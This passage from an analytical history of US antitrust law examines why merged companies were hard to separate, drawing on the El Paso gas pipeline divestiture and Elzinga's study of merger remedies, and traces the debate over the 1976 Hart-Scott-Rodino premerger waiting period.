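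His own plan gave the new company more Canadian gas than he had awarded in 1968 but, at least at first, the same amount of San Juan gas. The Supreme Court had sent the case back two years earlier largely over the San Juan reserves. The plan also barred El Paso from supplying new demand in California for the new company's first three years of operation, unless El Paso handed over more gas or the new company had already become a substantial seller there.

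### Who finally received the pipeline

In June 1972 Chilson again chose Colorado Interstate, this time from seven bidders. He was plainly worried about another round of appeals, so in *United States v. El Paso Natural Gas Company* (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, 1972) he named a group led by Apco as his second choice and ranked four ways of paying El Paso, so that the Supreme Court could substitute one for another without sending the case back.

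Chilson's preferred plan split El Paso's debt by having its bondholders exchange some of their bonds for new ones issued by the new company. Neither company would then owe anything on the other's bonds. The alternative was to borrow again at 8.5 percent or more, which would have cost gas customers at least $38 million extra over twenty years. The buyer would purchase 20 percent of the new company's stock and control the rest for five years through a voting trust, an arrangement in which one party votes shares that belong to others. El Paso's shareholders would receive certificates for the stock held in the trust, with rules to prevent El Paso's own interests from gaining control. Chilson considered this equivalent to the cash sale that the Supreme Court had ordered.

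Within weeks, another company, Coastal States, had acquired about 48 percent of Colorado Interstate's shares through a public offer. Chilson could no longer say that Colorado Interstate was the best candidate, because he knew nothing about how Coastal States would run it. Investigating would have meant more delay, so on August 30, 1972 he awarded the pipeline to the Apco group. He had twice chosen Colorado Interstate for its experience and financial strength. The Apco group's experience was in distributing gas within Alaska, and it had never run a federally regulated interstate pipeline.

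The Supreme Court affirmed the decree in 1973. Northwest Pipeline Corporation, which El Paso had set up in 1965, took over the system. The Alaska State Library's *ANGTS Companies*, a guide to companies involved in plans for an Alaskan gas pipeline, dates the transfer to February 1974, but it seems to have taken place on January 31. In *United States of America v. El Paso Natural Gas Company* (1975), the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado measured a ten-year restriction on El Paso from that date, and Northwest Energy, which became Northwest Pipeline's parent company, later reported results for only eleven months of 1974.

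The 1975 order still let El Paso keep its stock in Northwest Production, a gas producer that Chilson had earlier told it to sell, and nobody objected.

Accounts of the case disagree about how often it reached the Supreme Court. The congressional committees put the number at six, while Dougherty and David Watkiss, another lawyer in the case, told the Senate it was eight. The Court refused a petition from El Paso in 1958, issued opinions in 1962, 1964, 1967 and 1969, and affirmed the final decree in 1973, which makes six. The lawyers may also have counted other motions and petitions.

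### How much of the delay came from the merger

Dougherty blamed the 1959 merger for the length of the case, and for the years from 1967 onward he was mostly right. Chilson spent years dividing gas reserves, debt and contracts because Pacific Northwest no longer existed as a separate company that held its own. If El Paso had held only Pacific Northwest's shares, selling them would have left most of the reserves, debt and contracts where they were. Some mixing would have happened anyway, since El Paso was already negotiating for Canadian gas on Pacific Northwest's behalf in May 1957, but it would have been a much smaller problem.

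The Justice Department and El Paso lost the first three years after 1964 by agreeing to a settlement that the Supreme Court thought inadequate, so the merger does not explain that delay. Dougherty had some reason to blame something other than the department, because he worked there and it had also waited more than a year to ask for an injunction.

The companies should also have been easier to separate than most. Their pipelines served different regions, El Paso ran the old Pacific Northwest system as its own division, and the FPC had ordered it to keep separate accounts. Two merged companies in the same city, with the same customers and overlapping factories, would probably have been harder to separate.

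### What El Paso earned while it waited

El Paso's critics told the Supreme Court in 1969 that the company was making $22,000 a day from the illegal merger, or about $8 million a year. The Senate committee later put the profit at $10 million a year. The two figures could be estimates of the same profit in different years.

Payne did not deny that El Paso had earned the $22,000 a day, but he argued that it had lost money overall. By his account, El Paso had invested $579 million in the properties since 1957. After subtracting all of its income from them, the debt the new company would take over and other items, he was left with $146 million. El Paso would get $100 million in stock for that, a loss of $46 million. He expected it to lose another $40 million on shares in two related companies.

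Both claims can be true, because a business can earn money every year and still sell for less than its owner put into it. But the loss Payne claimed depended on a sale price under a decree that the Court then rejected. It also did not count whatever El Paso gained in California by not having to compete with Pacific Northwest, which was the main benefit that worried the government. Nobody seems to have measured that gain, and it may have shrunk as other pipelines arrived.

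El Paso also did less to prolong its case than Papercraft, though it requested the most important delay, the 1958 postponement that let the merger close before trial. After that it kept winning in the lower courts, and other parties brought all four appeals that ended in Supreme Court opinions. El Paso could keep the pipeline for years without breaking any order.

### What the sale could still restore

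Watkiss told the Senate that the divestiture had eventually succeeded, but he estimated that it had taken many millions of dollars and the work of hundreds of lawyers, accountants and others. He said it had also distracted El Paso's executives during an energy shortage and left the western gas industry without proper competition for a decade after the Supreme Court ruled the merger illegal.

Baer describes Watkiss as a lawyer who handled the case for the government. The 1971 and 1972 decisions list him as counsel for the Apco group, which won the pipeline, and list Dougherty as counsel for the Justice Department. Watkiss may have worked for the government earlier, but Baer was more likely mistaken. Watkiss had a reason to call the sale a success because his client won the pipeline. His description of the cost is more persuasive because it didn't particularly help his client.

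The sale created a separate company that lasted. Northwest Energy's annual revenue reached $820 million in 1978, and Williams was still expanding the pipeline in 2026. If the aim was to make El Paso give up what it had illegally bought, the case eventually succeeded.

But the Supreme Court wanted to restore competition in California, and by 1972 very little of it could be restored. Chilson found that neither El Paso nor any of the bidders had gas available for California's unmet demand. Customers there were competing for gas and pipelines were competing to find it, but suppliers were no longer competing for new customers. California was expected to need another 2.2 billion cubic feet a day by 1975. The new company might have had 100 million cubic feet a day to sell there from its San Juan reserves, less than 5 percent of the increase.

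An independent Northwest Pipeline could still look for its own gas, especially in Canada, and it might compete in California if supplies recovered. The FPC's staff doubted that independence would help much. In a 1972 brief supporting Colorado Interstate, they argued that making Colorado Interstate and the new company search for gas separately would weaken competition, because neither could afford to risk as much money alone.

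The shortage was bad luck, and almost nobody in the case expected it in 1968. If gas had stayed plentiful, the new company might have become a serious competitor, but it still would not have had the opportunity Pacific Northwest had in 1957, when a new supplier had to compete with El Paso alone. By 1967, El Paso and another established pipeline were both supplying southern California, and Pacific Gas & Electric had its own line from Canada. Ordering El Paso to give back the pipeline could not reopen the California contracts that other suppliers had won in the meantime.

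## Why merged companies could rarely be separated again

El Paso gave up the pipeline, but competition in California did not return, so whether that merger was reversible depends on what the word means. Calling a merger irreversible can mean any of these things:

- The acquired business no longer exists, so the buyer has nothing to sell.
- Somebody could rebuild the business, but only at great cost.
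- The buyer can still sell the business, but the sale comes too late to restore competition.
- The sale restores competition, but nobody makes up for the interim harm.

In 1976 the House Judiciary Committee was mainly worried that acquired businesses would disappear. Its report, which Baer quotes, described how, during the lawsuit, a buyer would replace, sell or absorb the acquired company's equipment, technology and trademarks, and move or dismiss its staff. The committee called restoring such a company "difficult at best, and frequently impossible". In a passage the Cato Institute quotes, the Senate committee called divestiture a "wholly inadequate remedy".

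Both committees were arguing for a bill. Much of the evidence on what happened to merged companies comes from *The Effectiveness of Relief Decrees in Antimerger Cases* (Elzinga, 1967), a doctoral thesis in economics. Elzinga had an office at the FTC while researching it and read the case files of both agencies.

### Businesses that disappeared

In 1955 *Farm Journal*, the leading American farm magazine, bought its main rival, *Country Gentleman*. It acquired a list of subscribers and the right to offer them *Farm Journal* for the rest of their subscriptions, but almost nothing physical. Most of the subscribers accepted the offer.

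The FTC ordered a divestiture about a year later, which was very quick for a merger case. By then *Farm Journal* had little left to sell except two trade names, its subscriber list and a list of advertisers. The FTC's hearing examiner considered a sale futile at that point. He compared *Country Gentleman* to a horse that had died after someone took its corn, and wrote that it was "the height of vanity to strew the bare corncobs over his grave".

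A faster lawsuit would have helped little, because *Farm Journal* could write to the subscribers as soon as it had the list. Only an order issued before the deal closed could have kept the two magazines separate.

A business can also disappear while all its equipment is still in use. Erie Sand & Gravel bought its main rival in selling sand from Lake Erie, a division of the Kelley Island Company that consisted mostly of three ships, some dock space and leases on more. The FTC filed its complaint in 1956 and ruled against Erie in 1959, but in 1961 a court of appeals sent the case back for more work on the market definition. Erie had sold one ship soon after the purchase and sold the other two in 1961, and all three went to work elsewhere. In 1962 the FTC dismissed the case because it could not order Erie to create a new competitor out of nothing.

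The FTC ordered Foremost Dairies to sell ten of the companies it had bought. According to Elzinga, the result matched the order for only two, in Philadelphia and South Dakota. In Texas, Foremost had already sold most of three companies' assets or combined them with its own. In Hawaii, it had moved two companies' production into a single new plant, so the FTC could have revived them only as delivery routes supplied by Foremost. In Virginia and West Virginia, Foremost had closed so many plants that too few were left for two companies. It sold what remained and left the area, so the sale replaced one dairy with another without adding a competitor. The FTC also let Foremost keep Golden State, which had been California's largest dairy when Foremost bought it.

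### Businesses that somebody could rebuild

Diamond Alkali bought a competing cement maker, Bessemer Limestone, in 1961. The same year, it closed its own cement plant in Ohio and sold the equipment, which went to Florida. When an FTC examiner ordered Diamond to sell the Bessemer plant in 1964, the company replied that the sale would put it out of the cement business. The sale would still leave only one producer, under a different name, where there had been two before the merger.

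The FTC's lawyers suggested that Diamond keep Bessemer for up to three years while it built a new plant, and then sell the old one. This would have restored two producers, but it required building an entire cement works and accepting perhaps six years of reduced competition. The merger was reversible if somebody was willing to do both. El Paso's was reversible in the same sense, although the main task there was dividing gas reserves and contracts.

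Courts disagreed about how much a buyer had to give up. Crown Zellerbach, a paper company, had put more than $14 million into the St. Helens business after buying it, and argued that it should give up only what it had originally bought. The FTC ordered it to give up the improvements St. Helens needed to survive as well, and the courts upheld the order.

In 1956 Reynolds Metals bought Arrow, which made decorative foil for florists in a leased building, and later moved the business into a new building that Reynolds owned. The FTC told Reynolds to sell the building along with the business, but a federal court of appeals limited the order to property that Reynolds had acquired in the purchase. Nobody wanted the foil machines without a factory, Litton Industries turned them down, and Reynolds never sold the business. The separation was physically possible, because the foil business was working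 in a building Reynolds owned, and a different ruling would have let a buyer take both.

### Sales that came too late

Union Carbide wanted to make polyethylene film, a thin plastic sheet, and in 1956 it illegally bought Visking, a company that made it. Seven years later it gave up the three Visking plants, but it kept another film plant that it had built in the meantime and run as part of its Visking division.

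Elzinga thought any company could copy what Union Carbide did. It could enter an industry by buying a company, prolong the lawsuit, use what it learned to build a modern plant, and give up the acquired plants when they were nearly ready to scrap. A court could order Union Carbide to sell factories, but the company would still know how to make film.

The damage to competition is less obvious than the unfairness. Union Carbide had entered the film business by buying Visking. If the new owner of the old plants could compete, customers had one more supplier than in 1956, and if the plants were obsolete, Union Carbide had taken Visking's place. El Paso is a clearer example of a late remedy, because other suppliers had won the California contracts before the sale.

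### Interim harm

Any merger that closes can cause harm before it is undone, even if it is easy to undo. In January 1956 American Radiator bought Mullins, the maker of Youngstown kitchens, for $36 million. In November 1961 it sold most of the business for $6.2 million to a group of independent investors, who revived the Mullins name. Elzinga rated this a successful restoration, but the sale did not compensate any customers who might have overpaid for kitchens during those six years.

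Customers may not have overpaid. American Radiator lost heavily on Mullins, and a company that raises prices on its customers usually does better than that. In other cases, such as Papercraft's, the acquirer clearly did well. Elzinga measured how long acquirers kept the companies they bought, which sets an upper limit on how long the harm could have lasted, but did not estimate the size of the harm.

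### Why shares were easier to sell

A buyer that holds only shares and leaves the acquired company alone avoids most of these problems, but not interim harm. The best-known example is the chemical company du Pont, which owned a large block of General Motors shares. In 1957, about forty years after du Pont began buying the shares, the Supreme Court ruled the holding illegal, and in 1961 it ordered du Pont to give them up.

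Opponents of the sale made alarming predictions, all of them about money. One estimated that du Pont's shareholders would owe $580 million in tax. Another expected the shares of both companies to fall by 20 to 30 percent, and a Canadian writer warned of a market crash on the scale of 1929. But after four decades, General Motors still had its own factories, managers and customers, so nobody needed to work out which ones belonged to du Pont.

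Shares offer this protection only while the business stays inside the company that issued them. Schenley Industries controlled Park & Tilford through its stock, and by the time the Justice Department settled the case in 1957, Park & Tilford was an empty shell. Its shares were worthless, so the settlement did not require Schenley to sell them.

### Elzinga's 39 cases

Elzinga set out to measure how often the government's victories restored competition. Ideally, the acquired business would become independent of the company that bought it, be strong enough to survive, and be separated soon after the merger. He originally planned to follow each restored company's profits for about five years, but the orders produced too few independent companies to do this.

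Elzinga instead sorted the cases by what had happened to the acquired business. His sample was 39 of the 81 cases that the government had filed under the 1950 law by the end of 1960. He left out cases that, by the end of 1964, were still pending or had been dropped or lost by the government. He also left out mergers of banks, utilities and cooperatives, which excluded El Paso, and a few cases with too little information.

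| Class | What put a case there | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | An independent company was back in business, or the government had stopped the merger before it took effect | 6 |
| Sufficient | The business survived under a less independent owner, such as a small competitor or a very large company from another industry | 4 |
| Deficient | The buyer sold a substantial business, but the order had one serious gap | 8 |
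| Unsuccessful | The buyer sold nothing or very little, sold to a major competitor, or sold a business that could not survive | 21 |

On this count, 29 of the 39 remedies, or 74 percent, were inadequate. Elzinga then adjusted the ratings for delay. A case dropped one class if the divestiture came at least three years after the purchase, and two classes if at least five years after. The Mullins sale, for example, fell from successful to deficient. After this adjustment, only four of the 39 cases were still adequate.

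In three of those four, the government had stopped the merger before the companies fully combined, and the fourth was a purchase of shares. The sample included Bethlehem Steel's merger with Youngstown Sheet and Tube, which a court blocked in December 1958, before the companies had exchanged stock or mixed their assets. It also included a purchase of Leonard Refineries that Standard Oil of Ohio had planned but agreed not to make.

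Outside the three mergers stopped before closing, the government obtained an adequate remedy in seven of 36 cases if delay is ignored, and in one if delay is counted.

Elzinga also found that in the 32 cases with enough data, the government had challenged acquisitions worth $1.13 billion, and the buyers eventually sold assets worth $328 million, or 29 percent. The Justice Department did better than the FTC, with 43 percent against 19 percent. These figures are a rough guide at best, because Mullins counted as a success even though it sold for about a sixth of its purchase price, and a partial sale may be enough when two companies compete in only one product.

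When the government did get some form of divestiture, it came an average of 66 months after the purchase. The FTC took an average of 19 months to file a complaint, and the Justice Department took 10.6 months. These filing averages include cases that ended without a divestiture, so subtracting them from the 66 months gives only an approximate figure, but most of the delay came after the government sued. Earlier notice might have saved about a year, but it would not have sped up the trials, appeals and sales.

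### How far to trust the results

People arguing about merger law cited figures from *The Antimerger Law: Pyrrhic Victories?* (Elzinga, 1969) for decades. Baer used them in 1996 to support two complaints, that merger cases took too long and that the remedies failed anyway. The failure rate quoted for remedies, 90 percent, counts delay as a failure, so the same slow cases are used as evidence for both complaints. A better figure for the second complaint is 74 percent, which counts only remedies that failed for reasons other than delay.

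Elzinga listed 46 cases that the government had won or settled, and classified 39 of them. Despite its small size, the study therefore gives a good picture of the merger cases of the 1950s that had ended by 1964. It is a weaker guide to the early 1970s, when the courts had become much more willing to rule against mergers.

The average of 66 months is probably too low for fully litigated cases. Baer points out that Elzinga mixed them with settled cases, which may have finished sooner. The cutoff at the end of 1964 also lowers the average by excluding the slowest cases. A lawsuit filed in 1960, for example, could enter the sample only if it ended within about five years.

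Elzinga insisted on an independent buyer. When a company buys one competitor and then sells it to another, the market still has one fewer competitor than before. The requirement may seem too strict, since the buyer most likely to want a brewery's plant and know how to run it is another brewer. But the standard was somewhat flexible. Elzinga rated Anheuser-Busch's sale of a Miami brewery to National Brewing as sufficient; National ranked sixteenth in the country, with 1.9 percent of the market. An even stricter rule about very large buyers from other industries only moved cases from successful to sufficient, so it did not affect the 74 percent.

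The classes depended on judgment. Elzinga admitted that he had no numerical cutoff for calling a competitor "small" or a loss of potential competition "obvious", and another economist could have moved several cases into a higher or lower class.

A bigger weakness is that the classes describe only what the government obtained and leave out what happened to customers. American Cyanamid was the only American company selling melamine, a chemical used in plastic laminates, when it bought Formica, a large user of the chemical, in 1956. The government feared that other companies would stay out of the melamine market because they had lost a major potential customer, and that rival laminate makers would worry about their supplies. In the 1964 settlement, Cyanamid kept Formica and sold a melamine plant instead. It also agreed to limit its own melamine production and to buy melamine from others. Elzinga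 rated the remedy deficient, mainly because the government would have to police these complicated rules for years. But by 1966 eight companies were selling melamine in the United States. The settlement may have had little to do with that, but a market with eight sellers was not obviously worse than a market with one.

### Weak orders and passive enforcers

Many of the 29 inadequate remedies failed because the government asked for very little, not because the companies had become too integrated to separate. The study is therefore weaker evidence for stopping mergers before they close than it would be if integration had caused all 29 failures.

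| Buyer | What it had acquired | What it agreed to sell | What it sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hertz | 37 vehicle rental businesses, for about $40 million | Up to 1,000 cars in Miami and 900 trucks in New York | 162 cars, plus trucks that came back to Hertz in a bankruptcy |
| Ryder | About 8,700 trucks | 400 trucks | About 240 in the year allowed |
| Scovill | DeLong Hook & Eye, for almost $1.8 million | Machines for making common and safety pins | $47,000 worth of machines |
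| Diamond Crystal Salt | Jefferson Island Salt, for about $5 million | Undeveloped property at Seneca Lake | The property, for $4,000, to a local resident |
| Automatic Canteen | Rowe, a vending company, for more than $8 million | 13 local vending businesses | All 13, for less than $2 million |

Trucks are among the easiest assets to separate from a company, but Hertz and Ryder kept nearly all of theirs because the Justice Department settled for the sale of a small fraction. Ryder did not sell even that fraction on time.

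Automatic Canteen also found buyers easily. It sold all 13 vending businesses between September 1958 and November 1959, then bought more than 13 similar ones. It kept what it had really wanted from Rowe, a factory that made 12 percent of the country's vending machines. Instead of selling the factory, it promised to offer half of its machines to other vending companies for ten years.

Scovill persuaded the FTC to let it sell only the machines for products that both companies had made. It kept DeLong's factory and staff, and an existing pin manufacturer bought the machines. Brillo, which had bought a rival maker of industrial steel wool, then cited Scovill's settlement in its own case. The FTC let Brillo keep the rival's plant and machinery and sell the trademarks and customer lists instead. A new competitor could not have made steel wool with those assets, so in practice the buyer had to be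 a company that already made it.

Hooker Chemical bought the country's largest producer of phenolic molding compounds, a type of plastic, and then the equipment of another producer, Monsanto. The FTC made Hooker sell the Monsanto machines, help the buyer with engineering and supply some of the raw material at cost for six months. A small company with too little money bought the machines and soon left the business, and the machines ended up with Union Carbide. Two producers had disappeared, and selling machines without the rest of the business did not bring back either one.

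Elzinga partly blamed judges who disliked breaking up companies and were often unsure they had decided the case correctly. But government lawyers also put much more work into winning than into deciding what remedy to seek. In the 1953 United Shoe Machinery case, which concerned monopoly rather than a merger, the economist Carl Kaysen thought the government had presented its evidence well. Its proposed remedy, however, came to ten pages of generalizations and ten minutes of argument in court.

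Scrambling may still have caused some of the weak settlements. If the government's lawyers expected to spend five years in court and then find nothing worth separating, a few hundred trucks might have seemed better than nothing. A judge who knew that a separation would be messy also had a reason to avoid ordering one. Elzinga's evidence does not neatly separate the failures by cause. The evidence for scrambling is strongest for companies like *Country Gentleman*, where no order could have worked after the closing. It is much weaker for Hertz, where the government could have demanded more at any time and might have accepted an equally weak settlement even if it had been able to delay the purchases.

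### Later studies

Later studies reached similar conclusions. Pfunder, Plaine and Whittemore (1972) examined merger challenges from the 1950s and 1960s, and Rogowsky (1982, 1986) examined those from the 1970s. *Some Empirical Evidence on the Effectiveness of Antimerger Relief* (Kouliavtsev, 2003) reports that both found the government's remedies had failed in the great majority of cases. The agencies relied too much on partial sales, rules of conduct and bans on future purchases. They sometimes designed a reasonable remedy but failed to check that the company had carried it out. Rogowsky found only slight differences between the two agencies' results.

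This agreement makes it less likely that Elzinga's results came from an unusual set of cases or a peculiar way of classifying them. It does not strengthen the case that scrambling caused the failures, since most of the faults on this list were the agencies' own. Kouliavtsev adds that the agencies still relied on such remedies in many cases in the 1980s, after Congress had given them advance notice of mergers and a waiting period.

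Kouliavtsev notes that current or former staff of the two agencies wrote all of these studies. They knew the cases well, but they had some interest in showing that enforcers needed stronger powers. They were unlikely to be flattering their employers, though, because they reported so many failures.

Kouliavtsev also points out that all of this research assumes the government challenged the right mergers. If a merger was harmless, a weak remedy may have been better for customers than a thorough one, because it left an efficient company alone. In the 1960s the government was winning cases against mergers as small as the one between Von's and Shopping Bag, so some of the failed remedies may have done no harm.

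## The waiting period Congress enacted in 1976 and the case against it

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act made companies report large mergers and wait before closing them. Unlike the failed Hepburn bill of 1908, it did not let the government forbid them.

### Earlier bills

According to the FTC, the Hepburn bill would have given companies that reported their plans some immunity after a year. President Theodore Roosevelt wanted new legislation, and businessmen, academics and labor officials campaigned for it.

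The idea regained wide support only in the 1950s. President Eisenhower asked Congress five years in a row to require advance notice of mergers, and the House unanimously passed a bill to do so. Supporters gave different dates for that vote in a debate on August 2, 1976, printed in the Congressional Record's *Antitrust Premerger Notification Act* (1976). Peter Rodino, the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, dated it to 1957. William Hughes, who managed the 1976 bill on the House floor, dated it to the 84th Congress, which sat in 1955 and 1956.

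Hughes was probably right. *Amending Clayton act, as amended, by requiring prior notification*, the House Judiciary Committee's report on the earlier bill, belongs to the 84th Congress. Rodino may have been thinking of a House subcommittee's hearings on advance notice in March 1957, which the Texas A&M University Libraries catalogue under the 85th Congress. The House would have needed to start again by then, because a bill lapses unless both chambers pass it before the Congress ends.

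Rodino had also brought a stricter bill out of committee in 1961, but it did not become law either.

### The argument for making companies wait

The case that supporters made in 1976 can be set out as four claims:

1. The government won about 90 percent of its merger cases.
2. It won too late, because an average case took five or six years.
3. By then, a court could seldom restore the competition that the merger had ended.
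4. The government could have acted in time if the companies had waited before closing.

Rodino made the third claim when he told the House that separating two merged companies was "like trying to unscramble an omelet". His main example in the speech was El Paso, although the government had sued in that case long before the companies combined their assets.

The House committee had a better example for the fourth claim in AMAX, a mining company. A court decided the government's case against AMAX's planned merger in less than two months, because the companies had agreed not to complete the merger until the court ruled. Companies gain from a slow trial if they have already merged, but want a quick ruling if they are still waiting. The AMAX case suggests that this difference in incentives caused much of the delay in other cases, and that merger law was not too complicated for a quick trial.

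But it was only one case, and the companies had volunteered to wait. Even a trial that fast would probably have outlasted the thirty-day wait the House was considering, so the government would still have needed the companies' agreement or a judge's order to keep them from merging before the trial ended.

The 90 percent figure describes only mergers that the government had chosen to challenge, while the waiting period would apply to every large merger. Rodino expected the House bill to cover about 150 mergers a year. Even if all 24 merger cases from 1968, the Justice Department's busiest year, had involved mergers large enough to be covered, about five mergers would have been delayed without a suit for every one that the department took to court. Counting the FTC's cases would lower that ratio somewhat, but neither agency would have objected to most of the mergers that had to wait.

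The case for a general wait therefore depended on keeping it short. Delaying five harmless mergers by a month might be reasonable in order to examine a sixth that would take years to undo, but delaying them by a year would be much harder to justify.

### How the House bill would have worked

The House bill applied when one company had at least $100 million in sales or assets and the other had at least $10 million. If the smaller company was the one being bought and was not a manufacturer, its $10 million had to be in assets. The purchase also had to give the buyer at least 25 percent of the other company's voting shares or assets, or more than $20 million worth of them.

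Edward Hutchinson, the senior Republican on the House committee, explained why the waiting period applied only when the purchase itself was large. The Senate's version had no such test. If Hecht's department store wanted to sell a delivery truck to its competitor Garfinckel's, he said, the two stores would have had to follow the same steps as for a merger.

Both companies had to file a notification with the FTC and the Justice Department and then wait thirty days. If neither agency planned to act, the agencies could end the wait early by publishing a notice. If either agency wanted more information, it had to ask within the thirty days, and the companies could not close the merger until twenty days after they had answered.

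Rodino and Hughes described the waiting period as thirty days with up to twenty more, which left out the time the companies took to answer a request for documents. If an agency asked for documents on the thirtieth day and the companies needed sixty days to produce them, they could not close until day 110. A company that answered slowly would now delay its own merger, which reversed the incentive under the FTC's notification program.

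The bill set a shorter wait of twenty-one days for cash tender offers, in which a buyer offers cash directly to another company's shareholders. Speed often determines whether these offers succeed, because a delay gives the target's managers time to find another buyer.

Under the bill, if an agency sought a preliminary injunction, the chief judge of the regional court of appeals would assign the whole case to one trial judge. That judge had to hear the request as early as possible, ahead of most other work.

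A company that closed a merger without reporting it or waiting could be fined up to $10,000 for each day it held the shares or assets. The maximum fine would have exceeded the roughly $4,000 a day that Papercraft had made from CPS, but it would have been less than half the $24,000 a day that Rodino said El Paso had made. A judge could also order a company to comply, so a very profitable buyer could not simply pay the fine and carry on. But the fine was only for failing to report or wait, so a company that did both and then completed an illegal merger would still keep its profits until the government won in court.

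### Why the law covered only large mergers

Rodino said that the bill would reach only the largest mergers because they were the hardest to undo. The earlier cases do not support this very well. *Country Gentleman* was a single magazine that no court could have restored, while du Pont could give up its large holding in General Motors without separating any factories or staff. The difficulty of undoing a merger seems to depend more on how thoroughly the buyer mixes the two businesses than on their size.

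Size had other advantages as a test. A large merger can affect more customers, and a company can tell from its accounts whether it has to report. John Seiberling, an Ohio Democrat who also supported the bill, told the House that Congress had drawn "clear-cut lines" to avoid endless litigation over which mergers the law covered. If companies had had to report only mergers that would be difficult to reverse, they would have argued in court over which mergers those were, and the agencies would have had to investigate each merger to find out whether it had to be reported.

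The price of a simple test was that it missed small mergers that could do lasting damage, probably including purchases like Papercraft's.

Supporters gave several estimates of how many mergers the law would cover. Hughes repeated the figure of 150 a year, but later in the same debate said the size limits would have covered 59 mergers in 1972 and fewer than 100 in 1975. All of these were small fractions of the several thousand mergers American companies made each year.

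### The automatic stay

The Senate Judiciary Committee had wanted to go much further. Under the bill it finished on April 6, 1976, the government could stop a merger for up to sixty days just by challenging it in court. During that time a judge would decide whether to grant a preliminary injunction, and the companies would have to show why the judge should refuse, according to Edward Schmults (1976), a White House lawyer who worked on the bill, in *Meeting with Attorney General Levi to Discuss Administration's Position on Antitrust Legislation*.

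This automatic stay would have changed the usual procedure by stopping the merger before a judge had considered any evidence and by moving the burden of proof from the government to the companies. Hutchinson told the House that the companies would have lost unless they proved either that the government had no case or that an injunction would do irreparable damage to others.

President Ford's administration had supported the Senate's proposals for injunctions but later withdrew its support. Rodino complained in a letter to Ford that the Deputy Attorney General had done so on February 19. The letter was mainly about another part of the legislation, which would let states sue over antitrust violations on behalf of their residents. By the spring, the administration favored advance notice but opposed any automatic stay.

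Senator Hugh Scott, one of the bill's sponsors, offered to compromise by putting the burden of proof back on the government and shortening the stay. Schmults advised Ford that negotiating might produce an acceptable bill. If the White House did nothing, Congress would probably pass a bill that Ford would have to consider vetoing, though a Senate filibuster might kill it.

Ford also heard objections to the bill from Senator Roman Hruska, a Nebraska Republican. *Meeting to Discuss Antitrust Legislation* (Duval and Schmults, 1976) records that Hruska set them out on Air Force One on May 7 and came to the Oval Office on May 19. Ford promised him an answer within a week.

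The sponsors eventually dropped the stay, which a White House memo in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Congressional* file on the bill attributes to strong opposition from the administration and others. The memo describes the removal as part of the final compromise, but Hutchinson said in August that the Senate had already deleted the provision.

Without the stay, the law gave the agencies time to investigate but no power to forbid a merger. When the waiting period ended, the companies could close unless the government had persuaded a judge to order them not to.

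The government won 90 percent of its cases, which helps to justify this compromise. Given enough time to collect evidence, an agency that nearly always won should have been able to convince a judge that it would probably win, so it had a better argument for a waiting period than for a lighter burden of proof.

But more time would not have helped in every case. In Von's and El Paso, the trial judges ruled for the companies after hearing all the evidence, and only the Supreme Court ruled for the government. A waiting period would have let the government present a fuller case earlier, but perhaps to the same judges with the same result. The Senate's stay would not have solved this either, since it would have ended when the judge refused the injunction, or after sixty days at the latest.

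### The Senate minority's case

The minority on the Senate committee objected to the stay and also argued that there was no emergency, because companies were making fewer mergers than before. The number had indeed fallen. Companies made 6,107 acquisitions in 1969, and the Consumer Federation of America, in a letter printed in the Congressional Record, put the number at just over 3,000 a year in 1976. The two figures may not count exactly the same transactions.

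With fewer mergers, a waiting period would catch fewer harmful ones but also delay fewer harmless ones. The balance between the two would stay about the same unless harmful mergers had fallen faster than the rest, and one cannot tell from the total number of mergers whether they had.

The minority's second argument, that both agencies could already ask for injunctions, was stronger. Hutchinson, who supported the House bill, replied that an agency needed advance information about a merger to get an effective injunction.

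The law on gathering evidence supported Hutchinson. The Justice Department could order companies to produce documents without filing a lawsuit, using a civil investigative demand. But the Consumer Federation pointed out that the department could not use one to investigate a merger that had not yet closed, even if the companies had publicly announced it. So although the department could ask a judge to stop a planned merger, it could not force the companies to provide the evidence it needed to convince the judge.

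Congress could have fixed that problem without a waiting period, and it did change these demands for evidence in another part of the Act. But the power to demand evidence was much more useful when the companies could not close the merger before producing it.

In opposing the automatic stay, the minority relied on Milton Handler, a leading antitrust scholar, who objected that it reversed the burden of proof. A company would have had to prove its merger lawful before going ahead, even though the government was the accuser. Hutchinson, too, called this "a radical departure" from Anglo-American legal principles. Congress dropped the stay, which fully met the objection.

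Treasury Secretary William Simon warned that delay alone could prevent a lawful merger. The government could then stop a merger without proving it illegal, and the companies would have no practical way to correct the mistake, because an appeal is of little use to a buyer once the seller has gone to somebody else.

This was the most serious objection, because it used the supporters' own argument against them. They wanted mergers to wait because a completed merger was hard to undo, but Simon pointed out that a merger abandoned because of the wait could be hard to revive. Congress therefore could not decide how long companies should wait on the basis of irreversibility alone. It also had to consider how likely each mistake was and how much harm it would do.

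Losing a lawful merger to delay was probably less harmful than letting an unlawful one close. A company that loses a lawful merger can often find another partner or build what it wanted to buy, while customers may have no way to replace a lost competitor. But far more lawful mergers than unlawful ones would have to wait.

The length of the wait mattered most, and the Senate's version set no firm limit on it. An agency could have asked for more information, received it, and then asked again within twenty days, restarting the waiting period each time. Hutchinson warned that the government could have used this to "thwart any acquisition". Repeated requests would in effect have given the agencies the power to forbid mergers, which Congress had refused to grant openly. The House bill allowed the agencies only one extension and left any further delay to a judge.

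By August, according to Hughes, Simon supported the House bill, so he seems to have objected to long or automatic delays rather than to every waiting period. The American Life Insurance Association, whose members were major investors, also said the legislation would not harm the capital markets. But no waiting period could fully meet Simon's concern, since even thirty days would be too long for some lawful deals.

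### Doubts in the House

The House committee had approved its bill 29 to 0, but several members raised problems with it in the August debate. They could not try to fix these problems on the floor because House leaders had brought up the bill under a procedure that allowed forty minutes of debate and no amendments.

John Ashbrook, an Ohio Republican, had heard that the bill could affect as many as 18,000 family-owned businesses and make them harder to sell when their owners died or retired. Hughes replied that it would cover no more than about 150 mergers a year. The two numbers do not necessarily conflict, because Ashbrook was counting all the businesses large enough to come under the law if a big company bought them, while Hughes was counting the purchases expected in a year. Seiberling added that the Small Business Administration, for one of its programs, defined a small business as one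 with no more than $9 million in assets. A business below that limit would be exempt unless it was a manufacturer with large sales.

Charles Wiggins, a California Republican, asked what would happen if the government examined a merger, did nothing, and sued after the companies had combined. He thought a court might block the suit under a principle called estoppel, because the companies had relied on the government's silence. The bill said only that the agencies' failure to act would not bar a later case. Seiberling thought the earlier silence would make the government's case harder to win but would not defeat it.

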